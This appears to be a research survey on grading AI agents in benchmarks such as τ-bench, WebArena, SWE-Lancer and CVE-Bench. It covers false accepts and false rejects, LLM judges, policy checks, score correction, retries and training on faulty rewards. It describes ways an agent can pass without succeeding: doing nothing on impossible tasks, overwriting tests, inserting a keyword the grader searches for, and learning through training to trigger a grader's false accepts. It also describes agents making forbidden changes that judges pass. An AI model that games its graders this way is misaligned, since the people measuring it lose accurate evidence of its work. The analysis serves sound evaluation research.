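Some τ-bench requests are meant to be impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed under the policy. The correct final state for these tasks is the starting state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns empty responses therefore passes all of them. These tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline set, which is lower than the score for returning empty responses.

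The paper introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven fail *outcome validity*, which requires that a task counts as passed if and only if the agent succeeded. Seven also fail *task validity*, which requires that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested. All ten have gaps in how they report results.

The checklist has three requirements for graders that compare states. The reference should include every state that a successful agent could reach, so that Dana's 10:00 flight would be accepted. The comparison should cover parts of the system that the agent had no reason to touch. The correct state should be complicated enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by making a trivial change or no change.

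Zhu and colleagues tested some of the faults and estimated their effect on scores, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | +38 |
| τ-bench, airline | Printing the whole database also passes a few others | +40 in total |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | +1.4 to +5.2 |
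| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | +31 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to +100 |
| OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer), Chrome section | Websites changed after release | −28 |

The paper puts misestimates at up to 100% in relative terms. The idle agent's 38% is an error of that size because the agent earned none of it. But most of these numbers describe what a fault makes possible, not how much it inflates an ordinary agent's score. For example, an agent that looks up Dana's ticket, finds that the policy forbids the change and explains why deserves to pass. The OSWorld figure equals the share of broken tasks, 13 of 46, so it is the true loss only if the agent would have solved all 13.

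### Repairs since 2025

When Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025, it also audited the simulated customers for the older tasks. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* reports that some ended conversations too early or left out conditions they were supposed to mention. In March 2026, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announced corrections to wrong expected actions, ambiguous requests and grading criteria. Many of these corrections came from an audit by Amazon, and some came from Anthropic. Princeton simply removed faulty tasks. Its *Benchmark* page lists a "clean" airline set with 26 of the original 50 tasks.

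*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified, a repaired version of WebArena with audited tasks and reference answers. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, changed 28 tasks in version 2.1. Several that no agent had solved turned out to have faulty instructions or outdated software, and after the repair none remained unsolved.

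Correcting references doesn't fully solve the problem of the idle agent, because a justified refusal and no response at all leave the database in the same state. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts check 112 τ²-bench runs and found three false accepts and eight false rejects. In one false accept, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent passed the conversation to a human without starting either return. This left the database unchanged, as the reference required.

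A benchmark can close this gap by also grading the reply. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares final states in all 507 of its business tasks, and in 30 of them it also grades the agent's last message against a written criterion. One criterion is that the agent must not reveal a hotel's confidential classification. A database comparison can't detect a violation, because revealing the classification doesn't change the stored data.

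### Matching strings and inspecting screens

The easiest way to grade a reply is to search it for an expected piece of text. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the *other* upcoming flights cost. Two are left, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. The database and all five expected actions match the reference, but the run fails because the reply doesn't contain "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. A text search can also pass a bad reply, since one that lists every possible answer contains the right one.

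A search through a log has the same weakness. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. In one attack, the agent makes the database pause and infers information from the delay, so the grader searched the database's log for the command SLEEP. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even where the database never executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overstated performance by 32.5%.

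OSWorld uses a separate script for each task to check the state of the computer after the agent finishes. A script can check almost anything, but it depends on details such as the internal names of buttons on a web page, and it fails correct runs when those names change. It also ignores the steps the agent took. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) instead splits tasks into subgoals and has a language model judge at each step whether the agent is making progress on one. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds the same shift across research on long tasks, where a single pass or fail is less and less informative.

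### How well graders agree with experts on web tasks

AgentRewardBench (2025) collects 1,302 web agent trajectories from five benchmarks. An expert reviewed each one and recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects, and whether it repeated itself. The paper then compares the experts' labels with the results of the benchmarks' rule-based checks and the verdicts of 12 LLM judges.

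McGill NLP, the research group hosting the results, ranks graders by *precision*, the share of accepted runs that the experts also considered successful. The rule-based checks reach 83.8%, a GPT-4o judge 69.8%, and WebJudge, a later system, 73.7%. So about one in six runs that the rules accepted had failed, compared with about three in ten for the GPT-4o judge. But precision doesn't measure false rejects, and the rules rejected many runs that the experts counted as successes.

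*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found the same fault. It audited failing verdicts on five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of them wrong, 10.7% because of the grader and 4.7% because the task was broken. On WebArena, 21.7% of the audited failures were the grader's mistake. One agent was marked as failing even though it had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, a similar share of the failures came from broken tasks, for example because a search engine had shut down.

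Better rules help. *TimeWarp* (2026) removes differences in accents, capitals, spacing and punctuation before it compares answers, and its checks agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of trajectories. The checks and the judge could still make the same mistakes, and the comparison didn't involve people. *PersonaTrail* (2026) compared a judge with people and found that they agreed on 97 of 100 web tasks, half of which the judge had passed.

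That is far better than the judges did in AgentRewardBench, but the tasks and the evidence given to the judges differ. When *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* withheld screenshots from two judges, 12 of one judge's verdicts and 13 of the other's changed, and together they detected fewer of the benchmarks' false rejects. Even a correct verdict can omit much of what the agent did. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people review all 165 tasks in a smaller version of WebArena and found that very different trajectories could receive the same final score.

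### Judges and forbidden writes

A company that deploys a customer-service agent has no reference state for each conversation, so it often relies on a judge that reads the transcript. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tests how well such judges work. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini handled airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench in 2,160 runs. Several graders scored the runs, including a simple rule that checks only whether the task calls for any change to the database and whether the agent made any. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the graders' verdicts.

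The rates below are calculated from Im's published results on whether the agent handled the request correctly. The last column covers 11 runs in which the agent changed the database when it should have left it unchanged.

| Grader | False rejects | False accepts | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state comparison | 20% | 16% | 0 |
| Simple rule (change expected or not) | 3% | 50% | 0 |
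| GPT-4.1 mini | 3% | 92% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 0% | 88% | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 30% | 6 |

As a judge, GPT-4.1 mini accepted nearly every run. In a typical case, the agent cancelled a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs, so repeating the call would not have exposed the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was much better without the policy document. When given the document, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also rejected 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered entirely correct.

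The simple rule's result in the last column is perfect by definition, because a run counted as a forbidden change only if the reference expected no change and the agent made one. The rule can't detect when an agent changes the wrong flight, and it missed 29 of the 53 runs in which the annotators judged that the agent was wrong to change the data or to leave it unchanged. Someone must also specify in advance whether each request calls for a change.

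The annotators found it hard to decide whether a run had followed the policy. Even after they adopted a narrower criterion, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.31). On that question, none of the graders did better than labeling every run "compliant".

Vaghasiya and colleagues suggest dividing the grading between fixed checks and a judge. In their benchmark, the checks determine whether the required changes took place, and the judge may assess only what the stored data can't show, such as the quality of an explanation. The judge can't overturn a failed check. In 420 runs, this grader's verdicts matched those of experts 95.5% of the time, and all 19 errors were false rejects. The team designed both the tasks and the grader, so the grader may do less well on someone else's benchmark.

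### Rules that a recorded trajectory can settle

Some rules concern the order of actions, not their result. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes an airline task in which the customer has a basic economy ticket, and the policy does not allow an agent to change the flights on such a ticket. The reference solution upgrades the cabin first and then changes the flights, but the agent tried to change the flights first. Either order could end with the same seat on the same plane, but only the reference order obeys the policy.

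A program can check such a rule by searching the recorded run for the forbidden event. If the event is there, the run broke the rule, and anyone can look at the step where it happened. If the event is absent, the run is over, and the record is complete, then this run obeyed the rule.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied two such rules to 1,368 retail runs from τ²-bench. In 17 runs, the agent accessed product information before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs still received full marks. In three runs, some of which may be among the 17, the agent broke the policy by updating an address after changing the items in an order. All three reached the right final state and received full marks.

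About 1% of these runs therefore passed despite breaking one of the two rules. The problem seems more common in the airline tasks. Im cites a study in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed airline data broke the policy even though the final state matched the reference. The tools may explain part of the difference. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), an airline's cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists, so it carries out a forbidden cancellation without an error. A retail tool that checks whether the order is still pending rejects a forbidden cancellation and leaves the data unchanged.

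A rule can be checked automatically only if the record contains the facts it depends on. τ-bench's policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change, but none of its 26 tools records that confirmation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) searched the customers' messages in 1,980 trajectories for explicit permission. Of these trajectories, 88.7% contained a change, and 52.5% contained explicit permission before a change. In the other trajectories with a change, the customer may have agreed in other words or not at all, and deciding which requires interpreting language. Similarly, a rule that allows cancellation within 24 hours can't be checked if the record has no times.

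Promises about the future are harder to check. If an agent tells Dana that her refund will "eventually" arrive, no finite record can show that the promise is broken, because the money might still come the next day. If the agent promises the refund within seven days, a record of those seven days shows whether it arrived on time.

Checking every step also multiplies false alarms. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the chance that a checker wrongly flags a compliant trajectory of *n* calls, if it wrongly flags each call independently with probability *p*:

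$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The trajectories in that study average about 15 calls. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of harmless calls would flag 26% of harmless trajectories of that length.

### One run and the agent behind it

Suppose a grader has established that an agent moved Dana to the right flight, charged the right card and broke no rule. That result covers one run, with one starting state, one customer and one set of random choices by the model. Certifying the agent would require showing the same for every starting state and everything a customer might write. For arbitrary agents, no finite set of recorded runs can show this, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method. For a particular language model, the number of possible conversations is finite but far too large to test.

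An agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next attempt. In τ-bench's original results, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded in all eight of eight attempts on only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, the chance of eight successes in a row would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The model therefore solved some tasks almost every time and others only some of the time, and one passing run doesn't show which kind a task is.

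Princeton's page for the clean airline set lists each agent's accuracy and consistency scores. One agent with 78.5% accuracy scores 0.50 for consistent outcomes, while another with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69, presumably because it fails the same tasks every time.

Repeated runs can still put an upper bound on how often a fault occurs. After 300 independent runs without a forbidden change, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This bound holds only if future requests resemble the tested ones, so it would not cover customers who set out to trick the agent.

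Another approach is to certify a small program that checks the agent's changes before they reach the database. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* uses a program that compares every attempted change with fixed rules and the current data, and blocks any change that breaks a rule. A replay of 100 conversations found no executed change that broke these rules. The program also blocked none of the reference's 49 changes when it received them in order. If the rules are correct and every change must pass through the program, the guarantee covers any agent in any starting state, as with the output filters and the restricted policy language Cedar.

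The program has to be correct, though, and receive the relevant data. Im tried a gate in which a language model reviewed each change, and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In one run, the gate rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, repeatedly citing a lack of confirmation that the order was still pending. The confirmation was 950 characters into a tool's output, but the gate received only the first 800.

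A gate with perfect rules would have let Dana's agent charge the Mastercard, because the airline accepts either card and only Dana's request excluded the Mastercard.

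## Statistical analysis: what grader errors do to scores, rankings and training

People usually add a grader's verdicts up into a score, rank systems by that score, let an agent retry until it passes, or train a model on the results, rather than use each verdict on its own. Simple arithmetic gives the effect of grading errors on scores and retries, but their effect on training is harder to predict.

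### From error rates to a score

Suppose a system is right on a share *p* of its tasks. The grader fails a share *r* of the right answers (the false-reject rate) and passes a share *a* of the wrong ones (the false-accept rate). The measured score *m* counts the right answers that pass and the wrong answers that pass:

$$m = p(1-r)+(1-p)a = a+p(1-a-r)$$

A system that is never right therefore scores *a*, and one that is always right scores 1 − *r*. Each extra point of true success adds only 1 − *a* − *r* points to the score. If *r* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.20, a true gap of two points between systems appears as a gap of 1.5. The systems stay in the same order as long as both have the same error rates and 1 − *a* − *r* is positive.

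The order can reverse if the error rates differ. In this invented example, *r* is 0.05 for both systems:

| | Truly right | False-accept rate | Points from right answers | Points from wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 0.20 | 57.0 | 8.0 | 65.0% |
| System B | 62% | 0.10 | 58.9 | 3.8 | 62.7% |

System B is better but scores 2.3 points lower. System A would score higher at any false-accept rate above 14.25%. A larger benchmark doesn't correct this. With 1,000 tasks, chance alone moves each score by up to about three points either way. With 100,000 tasks, it moves them by about 0.3 points, so the benchmark ranks the two systems in the wrong order almost every time.

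The same formula covers missing verdicts. Counting ungraded answers as failures raises *r* if some of them are right, and counting them as passes raises *a* if some are wrong.

### Recovering the true success rate

Solving the formula for *p* gives

$$p=\frac{m-a}{1-a-r}$$

which returns 60% for system A and 62% for system B. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with *a* and *r* estimated from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled.

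*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that calibrating a judge once and reusing the rates for every system assumes the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. If we use the average false-accept rate of 0.15 for both systems above, the corrected figures are 62.5% for A and 59.6% for B, which is still the wrong order. No other shared pair of rates with a positive denominator would fix the order, because the correction then applies the same increasing linear function to every score.

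A grader's error rates differ between systems, sometimes by a lot. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, using its original tests as the grader and the extended EvalPlus tests as the truth. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's wrong programs are closer to being right.

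For graders that give a numerical score, setting a separate pass mark for each system can remove this difference. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 such graders on maths answers. With one fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. With marks set so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is about what chance would produce. A test suite that only passes or fails an answer has no pass mark to adjust.

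Even with separate rates for each system, the correction is unreliable when the denominator is small. The first judge in the telecom audit had rates of 77.1% and 14.3% on disputed queries, so the denominator is 0.086, and a one-point error in the measured score becomes an error of almost twelve points in the corrected score. Small calibration sets add to the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected GPT-5.4's judgements of which items in different reviews of scientific papers were similar. The judge had wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, a rate of 3.2%, but a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

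*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of live customer transactions that reported no failures in one batch. If the judge never rejects a right answer, the formula gives a success rate of 100% for every false-accept rate below 1. The score therefore can't be used to estimate how many failures the judge missed, which requires human labels.

A safer method is to have people label a random sample of each system's own answers. Suppose they find that 60% of the sample is right, while the judge passes 66% of the sample and 65% of all the system's answers. The estimate is then 60 + (65 − 66) = 59%. This method doesn't divide by anything or assume that the judge has the same error rates for every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* discusses a refined version, PPI++, which multiplies the difference in brackets by a weight chosen to make the estimate more precise.

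### Retrying until the grader accepts

An agent that can see the verdict may keep trying until it passes. For a single task, let *p* be the chance that one attempt is right and *m* the chance that the grader accepts it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ending with a right answer within *N* attempts is, in Iyengar's formula,

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{m}\left(1-(1-m)^N\right)$$

The bracket approaches 1 as *N* grows, because the grader eventually accepts something. The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on *N*. *Odds Law* (2026) states the same limit in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − *r*)/*a*, however many attempts came before it.

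With *r* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.10, that factor is 9.5. On an easy task, where 80% of attempts are right, the odds rise from 4 to 38, so 97% of accepted answers are right. On a hard task, where 2% of attempts are right, only 16% of accepted answers are. Take an invented benchmark of 80 such easy tasks and 20 hard ones:

| Attempts allowed | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
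|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 3.6 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 78.1 | 7.2 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 79.4 | 9.8 | 11.0% |
| 20 | 80.9 | 17.4 | 17.7% |
| Unlimited | 81.2 | 18.8 | 18.8% |

By the fifth attempt, the agent has passed nearly all the easy tasks. After that, most of its passes are on hard tasks, where the grader accepts about five wrong answers for every right one. With unlimited attempts, the measured score is 100%, but almost a fifth of the answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit here is three attempts.

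Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They drew at least 200 attempts per HumanEval task from each model, accepted those that passed the original tests, and checked them with the extended tests. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that analysis. When the harm was set high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. The wrong programs that passed the original tests were also less readable than the right ones.

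Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have a higher "false positive" rate, meaning the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong. Iyengar's figures seem to contradict this because Iyengar means the share of *wrong* programs that pass. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 87% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs. Then 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against 4% of the strong model's, because the weak model writes far more wrong programs, even though the tests catch a larger share of them.

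False rejects do less damage when the agent can easily retry than when it has only one attempt. If *a* is zero, an agent with enough retries will reach a right answer wherever the model can produce one that the grader accepts. Iyengar studied a language model that checks patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. With one patch per task, discarding those the model rated below 0.5 cut the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some discarded patches were correct and the agent had no others to submit. A strict threshold became worthwhile when there were more patches to choose from.

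Asking more judges about each answer helps only if it filters out wrong answers faster than right ones. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges. Using the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, changed the share of tasks solved by −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it added 1.2 to 4.8 points.

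### Training on a grader's verdicts

Training changes which answers a model gives, whereas retries only select among them. In reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, the model writes several answers to each task, the grader passes or fails each one, and the training program makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Right answers receive an average reward of 1 − *r* and wrong ones receive *a*, so the difference is 1 − *a* − *r*, the same factor by which grader errors shrink the gaps between scores.

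Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training with a grader that makes random errors. The outcome depends on the rate at which the grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Training improves the model when this difference is positive, does nothing when it is zero, and makes the model worse when it is negative. In their idealised analysis, random errors slow learning but don't lower the final accuracy as long as the difference is positive, and a difference of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. They confirmed that the effect reverses at zero by randomly altering the grader's verdicts on Python tasks.

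With a fixed amount of training, slower learning still means a worse model, and false accepts seem to do more harm than false rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports Rad and colleagues' experimental results at a difference of 0.3. Accuracy was 20.8% with accurate verdicts, 16.0% when most errors were false rejects, and 14.6% when most were false accepts.

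Real graders' errors are rarely random. A test suite that misses a bug will miss it every time, so the model can learn to repeat the bug. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with deliberately faulty graders. When the grader always rejected correct answers written in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with an accurate grader. Graders that consistently accepted wrong answers did much more harm. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with an accurate grader, but it stalled at 64.3% with one kind of false accept and fell to 0.6% with another. The error rate before training did not predict the outcome, and some graders that rarely erred at first still ruined the model.

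Optimization generally finds a grader's false accepts, which are wrong answers that pass. Retries and training both select for acceptance, so they favour these answers as much as right ones, and the wrong ones may be easier to produce. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. Their evidence is narrow, because most of the studies use maths problems and 44 of the 46 that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

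Four comparisons measure what ordinary, unplanned grader errors do:

- Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 MBPP tasks, once with the benchmark's few original tests and once with about a hundred others per task.
- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 4,889 software tasks whose tests were known to accept a plausible wrong patch, and again after strengthening the tests.
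- Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained five models on 600 BIRD questions, with the original references and with corrected ones. The team had found faults in 372 of the 600.
- *TinyV* (2025) adds a small language model that re-examines maths answers rejected by a rule-based checker.

| Study | Main fault | Accuracy with the fault | Accuracy after repair |
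|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | False accepts | 0.2 points lower | – |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | False accepts | At most 55.5% by step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |
| Zhu and Kang | Wrong references | 5.7% to 12.1% lower | – |
| *TinyV* | False rejects | 51.8% | 54.5% |

Weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points in Zhang's experiment but hardly affected what the main model learned. *Arctic-SWE*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, found a substantial effect. The difference may arise partly because all of the tasks in *Arctic-SWE* had tests known to accept wrong patches, while Zhang used a general set. Zhang also judged that only about half of the rewarded false accepts were wrong programs, and trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for only 400 steps. Neither result is conclusive, since most of the comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* rest on a single training run.

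The *Arctic-SWE* experiment also shows why progress during training can mislead. By step 250, the model trained with weak tests had passed all eight attempts on 40.9% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model trained with stronger tests. However, the model trained with weak tests did worse on new tasks.

The faulty BIRD references can cause both kinds of error. Zhu and Kang also tried a training method that corrects for known error rates, and it brought no consistent gain. The method assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, but a wrong reference affects the same question every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found more tolerance for errors. Qwen models could be trained with up to 70% wrong answer keys in maths and science, while 50% harmed performance for other combinations of model and subject.

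A grader's error rates may also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers whose false-accept rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model it graded got stronger. They recommend measuring the grader's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

### Combining counterexamples, proofs and judges

Formal tools and judges have different weaknesses, so a grader can use them in turn. It rejects an action if a search finds a counterexample and a replay in the real system confirms it. It accepts an action if a prover proves it equivalent to the reference. It sends all other actions to a judge or a person.

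This example uses invented rates and assumes for now that every reference is right and that the formal tools make no mistakes. Of 1,000 actions, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. The search finds counterexamples for 200 of the wrong actions, and the prover confirms 350 of the right ones. That leaves 450 actions for the judge, 350 right and 100 wrong. If the judge assessed all 1,000 actions, it would reject 10% of the right ones and accept 20% of the wrong ones.

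If the judge's errors are independent of what the formal tools can settle, the same rates hold for the 450. The judge then rejects 35 right actions and accepts 20 wrong ones. But the actions that defeat a solver may also be the ones that confuse a judge, such as long queries or bugs that appear only on rare inputs. Suppose, then, that 60 of the judge's 70 false rejects and 50 of its 60 false accepts fall among the 450:

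| | Judge alone | Combined, independent errors | Combined, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right actions rejected | 70 | 35 | 60 |
| Wrong actions accepted | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| All actions accepted | 690 | 685 | 690 |
| Share of accepted actions that are wrong | 8.7% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The formal tools remove 75 of the judge's 130 errors if the errors are independent, but only 20 if they are shared. Testing the judge on all 1,000 actions would not distinguish the two cases, because its overall error rates are the same in both. To tell them apart, developers need to label a sample of the actions that reach the judge. A person who replaced the judge and erred on 5% of those 450 actions would make about 23 mistakes, but would have to review almost half of all the actions.

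A panel of judges looks like a cheaper solution. If nine judges each accepted 20% of the remaining wrong actions independently, a majority would accept only about 2 of the 100. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses a formula for the number of independent judges that a panel of *k* is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5, and that using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors.

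*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* mentions a system that calls a solver only when five models split three to two. This saves computing time and uses the solver where one vote can change the result, but it leaves unanimous mistakes unchecked. Running the formal tools before the models vote is safer when the tools are fast enough.

All these figures assume correct references. Suppose instead that 40 of the 700 actions counted as right are wrong because they repeat an error in their reference, and that the prover confirms half of them. The grader then accepts 20 wrong actions because of valid proofs, as many as the judge lets through in the independent case. Suppose also that 60 of the 300 actions counted as wrong are right but differ from a faulty reference. If the search finds counterexamples for two thirds of them, the grader rejects 40 right actions, each with a genuine counterexample. A judge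 that compares the remaining actions with the same references repeats these errors. A judge or person who reads the original request might notice some of them, but only among the actions left over after the formal tools have settled 550.
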